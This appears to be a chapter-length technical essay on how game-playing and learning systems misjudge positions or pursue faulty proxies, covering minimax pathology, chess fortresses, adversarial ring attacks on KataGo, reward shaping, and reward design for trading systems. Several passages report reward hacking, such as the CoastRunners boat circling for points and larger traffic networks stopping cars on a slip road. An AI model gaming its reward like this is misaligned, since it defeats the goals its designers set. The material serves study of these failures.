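Programmers have disagreed about how much the remaining errors matter. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, thought that searching dangerous lines further could reduce the horizon effect but never eliminate it. Amir Ban, another chess programmer, argued in 1998 that horizon errors limited a program's strength more than its search depth did, and that searching every line more deeply was a poor way to reduce them.

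### The argument that deeper search makes play worse

Berliner concluded in 1973 that programs designed like the best ones of the day could never reach master strength. He was wrong about that, and deeper search was a large part of the reason. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) credits Deep Blue's success partly to hardware that could search deeper trees. Yet around 1980, while chess programs were improving in just this way, Don Beal and Dana Nau separately produced mathematical arguments that deeper search should make play worse. The simplest version has four premises:

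1. Every position is won or lost, and the evaluation function labels it as one or the other.
2. The function is wrong equally often at every depth.
3. Its errors are independent, so a wrong label on one position says nothing about the label on the next.
4. The search stops before the game ends.

A small tree shows how minimax makes errors more common. White can choose move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. Both replies to A leave White winning, so A is a winning move. One reply to B leaves White winning but the other leaves White lost, so B is a losing move. The evaluation function is wrong 10% of the time.

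If the program labels the positions after A and B directly, it chooses correctly 90% of the time. Both labels are right in 81% of cases. In another 18%, exactly one label is wrong, so the moves look equal and a random choice is right half the time.

If the program searches one ply further, it recognises A as a win only if it labels both replies correctly, so it misjudges A with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. It mistakes B for a win only if it mislabels the losing reply and labels the winning one correctly, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. The chance of a wrong choice is the average of the two, 14%, so the deeper search is right only 86% of the time.

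The loss builds up as the search deepens. *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* (Luštrek, 2004) gives equations for repeating the step and finds that the error tends towards 50%, at which point the search is useless. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proves a similar result for an infinite family of regular game trees. As the search deepens, all the available moves become more likely to receive the same score, and the program then has to pick one at random.

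Nau noted that chess and draughts did not seem to behave like this. The third premise is probably the one that fails in these games, because two positions one move apart share nearly all their pieces and squares, so a function that misjudges one will probably misjudge the other. Suppose that in the small tree the labels for the two replies to a move are always wrong together. The program then misjudges A only 10% of the time. It never misjudges B, because swapping both labels still leaves one win and one loss for Black to choose from. The deeper search is now right 95% of the time, up from 90%.

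Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, tested a related idea, that neighbouring positions have similar true values. He used a game invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each square of a board holds a 1 or a 0 at random. The players take turns to cut the board in half and discard one half, and the last square decides the winner. The evaluation function counts the remaining 1s. Nau then built a second game with the same moves and evaluation function, but filled the board so that positions close together in the game tree were about equally strong.

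Twelve moves from the end, in positions with one winning and one losing move, deeper search had opposite effects in the two games:

| Game | Correct choices at depth 1 | Correct choices at depth 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pearl's game, unrelated neighbours | 63% | 52% |
| Nau's game, similar neighbours | 87% | 98% |

In Pearl's game, the evaluation function gets much more accurate towards the end, so a deeper search uses better scores. Searching deeper still made play worse, which counts against the idea that chess avoids this problem only because its late positions are easier to judge. Luštrek later measured how similar the scores of neighbouring positions are in real chess, using 450,000 positions from a game played by the chess program Crafty. The differences between a position's score and the scores one move later roughly followed a bell-shaped curve.

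But similarity may not be the whole explanation. Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, gave positions a range of values instead of two labels and added the same amount of noise to every score. They showed that deeper search can help without any further assumption about the tree if errors become rarer with depth, which breaks the second premise. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, explains that one move changes a position's value only a little, so positions a few moves from an even one are also nearly even, while many positions further down are clearly won or lost. Noise that could easily reverse the verdict on an even position will rarely make a clear win look like a loss. Deeper search did harm again when the scores could take only a few values, and harm was more likely when each position offered many moves.

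The fourth premise is also weak, since some lines in a real game end early. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran a program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search did harm with the function that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised them at various levels. In chess, neighbouring positions are similar, scores are finely graded and checkmate can come early, so it is hard to say which of these helps deeper search most. Still, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found situations in two chess endgames where looking further ahead led to worse choices, and found others in the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle.

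### Fortresses

The Beal–Nau argument does not apply to minimax when neighbouring positions share errors. But if the evaluation function makes the same mistake about every position the program can reach, searching more of them will not correct it.

This happens in a *fortress*, a position where one side is far ahead in material but can't break through. In an example from the mathematician Roger Penrose, Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, and White has a king and four pawns. Black is 29 points ahead by Shannon's piece values. But the queen and rooks can't move because they are behind a wall of pawns, and all three bishops travel on dark squares, so White draws by keeping the king on light squares.

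A beginner who knows how the pieces move can follow that argument. A search instead generates lines in which Black shuffles the bishops, White shuffles the king, and the material count never changes. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. But that is a hundred plies away, and the side with extra pieces can restart the count by giving one up.

*Diversifying AI* (2023), a study from DeepMind, tested Stockfish on Penrose's position and a set of variations. Stockfish scored some of the drawn positions as draws but failed on others, including one that only added a black pawn to a position it had scored correctly. The researchers suspected that it went wrong once the material difference passed some threshold. Stockfish also made the opposite mistake when it scored a position as a draw even though a white knight prevents Black from holding a fortress.

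*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) also describes a fortress in a computer tournament game, which Leela built from a lost position to draw against Stockfish. Stockfish put its own advantage at +7 after examining 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than a hundred moves. The paper equates +3 with a winning chance of over 99%. Leela's network could apparently judge something that Stockfish's far larger search did not reveal, so a more accurate score helped more here than extra depth.

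A wrong score does damage only while the program can still avoid a draw. If Stockfish could either enter a drawn fortress that it scored at +7 or keep a winning position that it scored at +2, it would choose the fortress and lose half a point.

### Blind spots in learned scores

Stockfish had been scoring positions with a neural network for several years by then, so training on billions of positions had not removed the problem. Go programs turned out to have a worse problem.

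In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program, called the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from games against KataGo, and it could use KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo was much stronger than the best human players. Amateurs could still beat the adversary.

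The adversary found a shape that KataGo misjudged. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo estimated its chance of winning as almost certain until it was too late to save the ring. A human player can see the danger coming. One member of the team learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman Go programs.

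More search did not reliably protect KataGo from the adversary. A later version of the adversary could beat it even when KataGo used ten million visits per move, where a visit is one pass of its search through the tree of possible moves. As in a fortress, this is probably because nearly every position the search examines contains the same ring, so the network makes the same error about all of them. The network most likely makes this error because KataGo learned mostly from games against itself, in which neither side tried to build and attack rings like these.

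KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: alternating between training new adversaries and training KataGo against them, and replacing the type of neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary.

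| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by a new ring attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Between the two tests, the developers added positions from the earlier attacks to the training data. The adversary that beat the May version used a larger, more oblong ring. These win rates are lower than those against the undefended KataGo, so the training made attacks harder. It seems to have taught the network about particular rings but not a general rule for when a ring is safe.

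KataGo, a superhuman program, wrongly rated itself almost certain to win while losing to a weak opponent. This can look like reward hacking, but KataGo gained nothing by its own measure, since its training rewards winning. Berliner's program also did badly by its own measure, finishing five points down in its count of material. Both programs had the right target but misjudged their positions, so developers could learn from the defeats, as KataGo's developers have partly done.

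## Points and captures as rewards in learning systems

A learning system can also judge positions accurately and still fail if its reward differs from what its designer wants. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess learner only for winning, and not for subgoals such as taking pieces, because the learner might find a way to take pieces even if that means losing the game.

Suppose a chess-playing system receives a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A beginner rarely wins, so the designer adds 0.1 for each point of material captured. Capturing 25 points and then losing gives a total of 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, while checkmate without any captures gives 1. Training therefore favours the loss, as it will whenever a loss brings over 20 more points of captures than a win.

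The obvious fix is a smaller bonus. A player can capture at most 103 points in a game, and only if the opponent first promotes all eight pawns to queens. At 0.009 per point, captures can add at most 0.93, so every win earns a higher reward than any draw, and every draw a higher reward than any loss.

Training raises the average reward, so extra captures can make up for more frequent losses even when they could never outweigh a loss in a single game. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns −1 and each captured point earns 0.009. A careful style that wins 90% of games, loses 10% and captures 5 points on average earns 0.8 + 0.045 = 0.845 per game. A greedy style that wins 80%, loses 20% and captures 35 points on average earns 0.6 + 0.315 = 0.915, so training favours the greedy style even though it loses twice as often. A smaller bonus would rule out this trade but allow milder ones, and would give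 a beginner less to learn from.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids the problem at any size. Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*. In their version, the designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every situation a number. When the learner moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

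F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. Over a game of three moves, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each situation in the middle appears twice with opposite signs and drops out, and the same happens in a game of any length. If the designer sets Φ to zero at the end of every game, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting position is the same whatever the learner does, so shaping changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount:

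J′(π) = J(π) − Φ(s₀).

The best policy therefore stays the best. A nearly best policy also stays nearly best, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

In the chess example, Φ is 0.1 times the material balance, which is the learner's material minus the opponent's. Rewards are not discounted, and the learner loses no pieces in either game.

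| | Captures 25 points, then loses | Mates without a capture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra reward during the game | +2.5 | 0 |
| Extra reward when Φ returns to zero at the end | −2.5 | 0 |
| Result of the game | −1 | +1 |
| Total | −1 | +1 |

The learner still receives a reward as soon as it takes a piece, but loses that reward when the game ends. If the designer forgets to set Φ to zero at the end of the game, the losing game keeps its 2.5 and the total is 1.5 again.

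The discount factor in the formula is just as easy to forget. Suppose γ is 0.99, the designer sets the reward to plain Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the learner wins a queen and then loses its own ten moves later. It gains 0.9 at once and loses 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, about 0.81, so it ends up 0.09 ahead with no lasting gain in material. The correct formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), removes this surplus by rewarding the capture slightly less and then deducting 0.009 on each move that the learner keeps its lead.

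Wiewiora (2011) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common learning methods, potential-based shaping has the same effect as using Φ as the learner's initial estimate of each situation's value. Piece values then serve as an estimate that experience can correct, rather than as a target. Sutton and Barto likewise recommend putting a designer's prior knowledge in the initial policy or value function rather than in the reward.

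### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem holds for any potential function Φ, so it does not guarantee faster learning. Φ could, for example, give high values to positions where the learner has lost its queen. The best policy would stay the same, but the learner would waste many games early in training giving its queen away.

A useful potential resembles the true value function. If Φ equalled the best achievable return from every situation, a learner could find the best move by looking one step ahead. Ng and colleagues tested rough estimates of this return on a grid that a learner had to cross from corner to corner. Each step gave a reward of −1, and one attempted move in five went in a random direction. They set Φ to minus the rough number of steps expected to remain, calculated by dividing the remaining distance by 0.8. Both this potential and one half as large sped up learning.

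The theorem also concerns only how policies rank, so it does not determine which policy a learner will have found when training stops. Two learners with different potentials could stop at different suboptimal policies. If the original reward is wrong, shaping preserves the error, and a potential that speeds up learning just leads the learner to the wrong policy sooner.

### The bicycle and the boat

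In the 1990s Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), reports that the program learned to balance with a penalty for falling over as its only feedback. After about 500 falls on average, it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

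The harder task in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) was to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that they at first rewarded riding towards the goal but did not punish riding away from it. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, receiving a reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and no penalty on the other half.

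Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, followed by a goal worth 100. Each move before the goal has a reward of −1, so going forward one position and back again loses 2, and the best policy is to go straight to the goal. With a bonus of 3 for each forward move, the same detour earns +2 for the forward move and −1 for the backward move, a total of +1. The learner can then increase its total indefinitely by repeating the detour and never reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 at each position, the backward move loses an extra 3, and the detour again loses 2 overall.

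The best-known example of a program looping for points comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the course and get nothing directly for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained on the game. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the program circled in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

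DeepMind (2020) classes the target points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. The boat kept its points when the targets reappeared, so it could keep scoring by circling. If the reward were potential-based, with Φ as the number of targets currently down, the boat would lose its points each time the targets came back, and circling would earn nothing overall. But that change alone would not make the boat race. The potential-based bonuses would cancel out and the score contains no reward for finishing, so all policies would earn the same. The designer has to reward finishing the course before shaping can help.

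Loops like this are fairly common. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions earlier reports of learners that circled to collect small, repeated rewards in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist. It also cites a program that learned Pong from a reward model (a network trained to predict human judgements) and kept hitting the ball back and forth without winning the point.

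### Clipped scores

A designer can also change the task without adding any reward. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen in the 2010s, was trained on games that award points on very different scales. To use the same training settings for all of them, its developers clipped the rewards, counting any gain in score as +1 and any loss as −1.

In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points. After eating a power pellet, the player can eat the four ghosts for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points, a total of 3,000 points, or as much as 300 pellets. Clipping makes every scoring event count as 1, however many points it earns, so the four ghosts together are worth only four pellets and a learner has little reason to chase them.

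DeepMind researchers later replaced clipping with a method that rescales the learner's value estimates as training proceeds. Their Ms. Pac-Man player then began hunting ghosts. Clipping had made training more stable, but comparing the game scores of a human and a learner trained with clipping meant comparing players with different objectives.

### How OpenAI Five's rewards worked

Hand-made intermediate rewards sometimes work. In the video game Dota 2, each team of five heroes tries to destroy the ancient, a building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five, which learned the game mainly by playing against itself, made about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game. A single reward at the end would give it little information about which decisions mattered.

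Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that team members drew up a list of rewards at the start of the project, from their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. Some of the entries were:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
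| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |

A kill brings a lot of gold and experience, which earn rewards of their own, so the designers subtracted 0.6 for each kill to keep the total reward from being too high.

They then adjusted the rewards in several ways. From each hero's reward they subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes, so a team gained only by doing better than its opponent. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, which reduces it to about a tenth after 45 minutes. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, and without this weighting the large rewards near the end would have dominated training. Finally, a setting called team spirit, τ, controlled how far heroes shared their rewards:

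rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where ρᵢ is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the team average. A low τ early in training made it easier for each hero to learn which of its own actions had paid off. The designers ultimately wanted τ = 1, where only the team's success counts.

Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledge that its guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after spending or losing the gold, so the reward does not cancel out.

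In principle, then, a team could have earned more reward from gold than from winning. With τ = 1, each hero's reward is 10 higher for winning than for losing, because the loser's reward is the negative of the winner's. Leaving aside discounting and the other rewards, a team could earn the same 10 by collecting about 8,300 more gold than its opponent at the start of the game, or about 64,000 more after 40 minutes.

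There are probably two reasons why this did not spoil the play. First, gold buys equipment that helps a team win, and a team can seldom keep out-earning an equally strong opponent without also winning fights and territory. Second, the time weighting reduces the incentive to prolong a won game for more gold, although the designers introduced it for a different reason.

The developers could also check the result against the actual goal. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, though its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. (Both sides had to choose from 17 of the game's 117 heroes.)

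In a smaller experiment, OpenAI removed the intermediate rewards and trained a program only on winning and losing. To the researchers' surprise, it learned to beat a hand-coded program consistently, reaching a skill rating of 155 compared with the hand-coded program's 100. But it needed much more training than a program with the full list of rewards, and it seemed to play the opening less well. The experiment was too small to tell whether a program trained only on results could have beaten OG.

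### When a proxy is safe without limit

OpenAI Five's rewards remained a useful proxy for winning through ten months of training, but they might not with more. To remain so under any amount of training, they would have to be unhackable in the sense that Skalse and colleagues defined.

Their theorem rules out nearly every useful proxy if the learner can use any policy. Potential-based shaping is an exception because it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, which preserves their ranking. The capture bonus of 0.009 puts finished games in the right order but fails because it ranks the greedy style above the careful one.

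Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy reward can fail even in a simple task. Their example is a robot that can clean or leave each of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it only eight policies. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

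Equal rewards for all three rooms can also go wrong, because cleaning two rooms always earns more than cleaning one. This is safe if the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, since any two are worth more than the third. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning only the kitchen is worth more to the owner than cleaning the attic and bedroom (2.5), but it earns less reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds if the learner considers only policies close to the best proxy score, or only policies that choose almost every action without randomness. The problem is therefore not confined to poor policies that a good learner would avoid. They conclude that designers have to limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, or avoid relying on reward maximisation.

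They also concede that their definition may be too strict. It classes a proxy as hackable even if the proxy is wrong only about a policy that scores badly on it but would be excellent for the owner. Their example is a robot that is supposed to learn to wash dishes but could solve climate change. Training on the proxy is unlikely to find that policy, so ranking it too low does no harm. Experiments are needed to determine whether a hackable proxy causes trouble in practice.

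### More capable learners and sudden failures

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks on each proxy and then measured the true reward. To make a learner more capable, they mainly enlarged its network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the setting.

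| Setting | Proxies tested | Proxies that led to low true reward | Of these, sudden changes in behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the program controlled cars joining a motorway among simulated human drivers. The true goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the slip road. As an example with invented figures, suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and 2 are waiting to join. If all 22 travel at 15 metres per second after the merge, the average speed is 15. If the 2 remain stopped and the other 20 travel at 18, the average is 16.4, even though 2 cars never finish their journeys.

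The behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size. Smaller networks merged, while larger ones blocked the slip road. Tests on only the smaller networks would have shown no sign of the failure. This resembles the extremal form of Goodhart's law, since the proxy broke down when the learner found a kind of behaviour that weaker learners had not.

Other ways of making the learner more capable had similar effects. In Riverraid, when the penalty for jerky flying was too small, longer training at first raised both the proxy and the true reward, but then the true reward fell. Finer control of the cars' acceleration left the traffic proxy about the same and lowered the true reward.

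The proxy and true reward had a clear positive correlation across test runs in most of the settings, even in cases where training on the proxy did harm, so a simple check of the proxy would not have revealed the problem. Only the task that replaced journey time with speed had a negative correlation. A designer who checks that a proxy tracks the goal in existing data therefore learns little about what a stronger optimiser will do with it.

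The insulin result is more debatable, because a patient who can easily afford insulin might call it a success. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, with an emergency visit at about $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more.

Riverraid was the only game among the four settings, and greater capability often helped there. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points. However, some learners found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where they could collect the proxy reward without flying. Because the researchers chose the nine proxies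 themselves, five failures out of nine is weak evidence of how often designers' own proxies fail. The experiments do show that a more capable learner can do worse with the same reward.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect problematic policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but no detector worked on every task. Given one acceptable and one problematic policy, each of the three detectors they reported identified the problematic one less than 60% of the time on at least one task, compared with 50% for guessing.

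More recent work aims for a weaker guarantee than an unhackable proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the corrected reward does at least as well on the true reward as a chosen reference policy. This rules out reward hacking in the narrower sense that Laidlaw and others proposed.

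The value of the guarantee depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference is a chess policy that wins 60% of its games. A learner could reach 80% during training, then fall back to 61% while still raising the corrected reward, and the guarantee would hold. The guarantee also applies only to the policy that maximises the corrected reward. A learner that stops short of the maximum, as most do in complicated games, could finish below 60%.

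## Profit measures used to train trading systems

The designer of a trading system that learns from profit has to decide when a gain or loss counts. *Realised profit* counts it only when the system closes the position. Suppose the system buys one share in each of two companies at 100, and one rises to 105 while the other falls to 95. If it sells the first and keeps the second, it has a realised profit of 5, but its cash and remaining share are together worth the same 200 as before. Training on realised profit therefore favours selling shares that have risen and keeping those that have fallen for as long as possible.

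*Marked-to-market profit* also counts open positions, at their current market price. With c for cash, q for the number of shares held and m for the mid-price (halfway between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest any seller asks), the portfolio is worth

V = c + qm.

The reward at each step is the change in V. Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, points out that these rewards add up to the total change in V over the period. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a form of potential-based shaping, in which the potential is in effect the value of the shares held. Without this shaping, price changes would affect the reward only at the end, when the system sold its shares. The measure still overstates the value of a large holding, because selling it all would push the price below m.

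### Compounded wealth and the Sharpe ratio

Adding up profits suits a system that trades the same number of shares each time. If it reinvests its gains, returns multiply instead. With R for the return in each period, wealth after T periods is

W_T = W₀(1 + R₁)(1 + R₂)…(1 + R_T).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the designer can give the learner ln(1 + R) at each step.

The logarithm also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose a bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise. A system that maximises expected wealth stakes everything on every bet, because each one gains 20% on average. It has a 99.4% chance of losing everything within ten bets. A system that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth stakes a fifth of its wealth each time, and its wealth grows by about 2% a bet in the long run.

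The Sharpe ratio accounts for risk by dividing a strategy's average return in excess of the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of those excess returns.

| Measure | Strategy A | Strategy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly returns | 2%, 1%, 2%, 1% | 12%, −8%, 12%, −8% |
| Sum of returns | 6% | 8% |
| Compounded gain | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Sharpe ratio | 3 | 0.2 |

A's returns average 1.5% and always lie 0.5 percentage points from that average, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 3. B's returns average 2% and always lie 10 points from that average, which gives a ratio of 0.2. A system trained on summed returns would choose B, one trained on the Sharpe ratio would choose A, and one trained on compounded wealth would barely distinguish them.

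There is a good argument for A. An investor who can borrow at the risk-free rate could put a third more money into it and match B's 8% without a single losing month. But the Sharpe ratio also penalises good luck. If A's third return were 12% instead of 2%, the investor would be better off, yet the ratio would fall from 3 to 0.86. (A strategy can also score well by making steady gains until a rare, large loss, as LJM did.)

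### A Sharpe ratio for every step

The Sharpe ratio belongs to a whole period, and the effect of one return on it depends on all the others, so it doesn't supply a reward at each step. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, use a substitute called the *differential Sharpe ratio*. The system keeps a moving average M of its returns and another, N, of its squared returns. After a new return R it moves each a small fraction η of the way towards the new value:

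M → M + η(R − M) and N → N + η(R² − N).

The running Sharpe ratio is S = M/√(N − M²). The reward is the rate at which S starts to change as η rises from zero:

D = [N(R − M) − ½M(R² − N)] / (N − M²)^(3/2).

This simplifies to D = z − ½S(z² − 1), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the new return exceeds the moving average. The first term rewards a higher return, and the second penalises a return far from the average in either direction.

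Suppose the system has been earning strategy A's returns, so M is 1.5, N is 2.5 and S is 3. The reward is then 1 for another return of 2% and −1 for a return of 1%. A return of 12% gives a reward of −639, which is lower than the −559 for a loss of 8%, because 12% is further from the average. The reward is highest for a return of about 1.67%.

The sum of these rewards differs from the true Sharpe ratio for two reasons. First, the formula is a linear approximation, accurate only for small changes. With η at 0.01, the 12% return would lower the running ratio from 3 to 1.39, but the reward implies a fall of 6.39, to well below zero. Second, the moving averages give recent returns more weight, whereas the true ratio weights every month equally.

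The approximation can still be useful. Moody and Saffell trained systems to switch between US shares and Treasury bills, retraining them each year on the previous 20 years of data. In a test from 1970 to 1994, with a trading cost of 0.5%, following the systems' majority vote produced an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.34 for holding shares. A second learning method reached 0.63. The test didn't include a system trained on plain profit, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on the differential ratio gave more consistent returns than training on profit.

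### Optimising the true ratio

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) removed the approximation. The reward at each step is the exact change in the Sharpe ratio of the returns so far, and these changes add up to the final ratio. The learner also receives the running average of the returns, the running average of their squares and the number of returns, since the effect of the next return on the ratio depends on them.

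The method was tested on 11 sector indices of the S&P 500 between 2006 and 2021. In the training years it reached an average Sharpe ratio of 13.33, compared with 10.51 for the differential version. In later test years the two scored 0.51 and 0.53 respectively. The exact reward had mainly helped the learner fit past prices, so the mismatch between the two ratios mattered little compared with the difference between past and future prices.

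Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, leave the reward as the plain return and change how the learner combines rewards. A standard value function estimates the sum of future rewards. Theirs estimates several statistics from which the Sharpe ratio follows, such as the number of returns n, their sum s and the sum of their squares k. Each return r updates these by

(n, s, k) → (n + 1, s + r, k + r²).

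Working back from the end of strategy A gives the statistics (1, 1, 1), (2, 3, 5), (3, 4, 6) and (4, 6, 10). The average is 6/4 = 1.5, the variance is 10/4 − 1.5² = 0.25, and the ratio is exactly 3.

On the same sector indices, Tang and colleagues report a test Sharpe ratio of 1.12 for their method, 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' method and 0.29 for the differential ratio. These are averages over only five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22 respectively, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

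The method also has a theoretical weakness. Its statistics cover only future returns, so the best choice for the rest of a period may not be the best for the whole period. Suppose the first month returned 12%. For the remaining two months, returns of 2% and 1% give a ratio of 3, while returns of 18% and 6% give only 2. Over all three months, the first option has a ratio of 1.0 and the second has 2.4.

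Ma, Liu and Xia (2025) prove in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that their method reaches the highest possible Sharpe ratio. The method sets a weight on risk, finds the best policy for that weight, resets the weight to that policy's Sharpe ratio, and repeats. The proof covers problems with a finite number of situations and fixed probabilities, conditions that real markets are not guaranteed to meet.

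### Penalties for drawdowns and inventory

A *drawdown* is the fall from a portfolio's highest value so far, usually as a percentage of that value. Strategy A never has one, and strategy B has one of 8% twice. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, subtract a penalty from a differential Sharpe reward:

reward = D − λ(increase in drawdown)²,

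where λ sets the size of the penalty. Squaring makes sudden falls expensive. If the drawdown grows by 8 points in one day, the penalty is 64λ, but if it grows by 1 point a day for eight days, the total is only 8λ. A system trained this way has less reason to avoid a slow decline.

Some designers penalise losing periods instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) divides the average return by the *downside deviation*, the square root of the average squared loss, with gains counted as zero, so a lucky month no longer lowers the score. Strategy B scores 0.35, but strategy A has no score because it has had no losses, so the formula divides by zero.

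Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, argue that using any single measure encourages reward hacking, and combine four. Three of the four terms rise with the average return, though, so they partly overlap. The designer must also choose the weights, and trying many combinations on past data reintroduces the selection effect.

Market makers need a different kind of penalty. They offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference, or spread, when both orders go through. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2018) gives an example in which the mid-price is 100.25 and the market maker offers to buy 100 shares at 99.50 and sell 100 at 101. If both orders go through, it earns 150. If only the buy order goes through and the mid-price then falls by 2, it gains 75 from buying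 below the mid-price but loses 200 on the shares, for a net loss of 125.

Its marked-to-market profit at each step is therefore

profit = gains from trading at better than the mid-price + qΔm,

where Δm is the change in the mid-price. Spooner and Savani found that systems trained on this profit built up large holdings and in effect bet on price movements. They tried removing a fraction η of any gain on the holdings while leaving losses intact:

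reward = profit − max(0, ηqΔm).

With η at 0.6, holding 100 shares while the price rises by 1 and then falls back gives a reward of 40 for the rise and −100 for the fall. The total is −60, even though the actual profit is zero. Unlike potential-based shaping, this deliberately changes the best policy.

The change made profits much steadier. On HSBC shares, the standard deviation of daily profit fell from 155 to 11, in units of 10,000 market spreads, and the average rose from −12 to 14. On Santander shares, the standard deviation fell from 256 to 13, but the average also fell, from 40 to 6, so a firm that wanted only the highest average profit might prefer the original reward for that stock.

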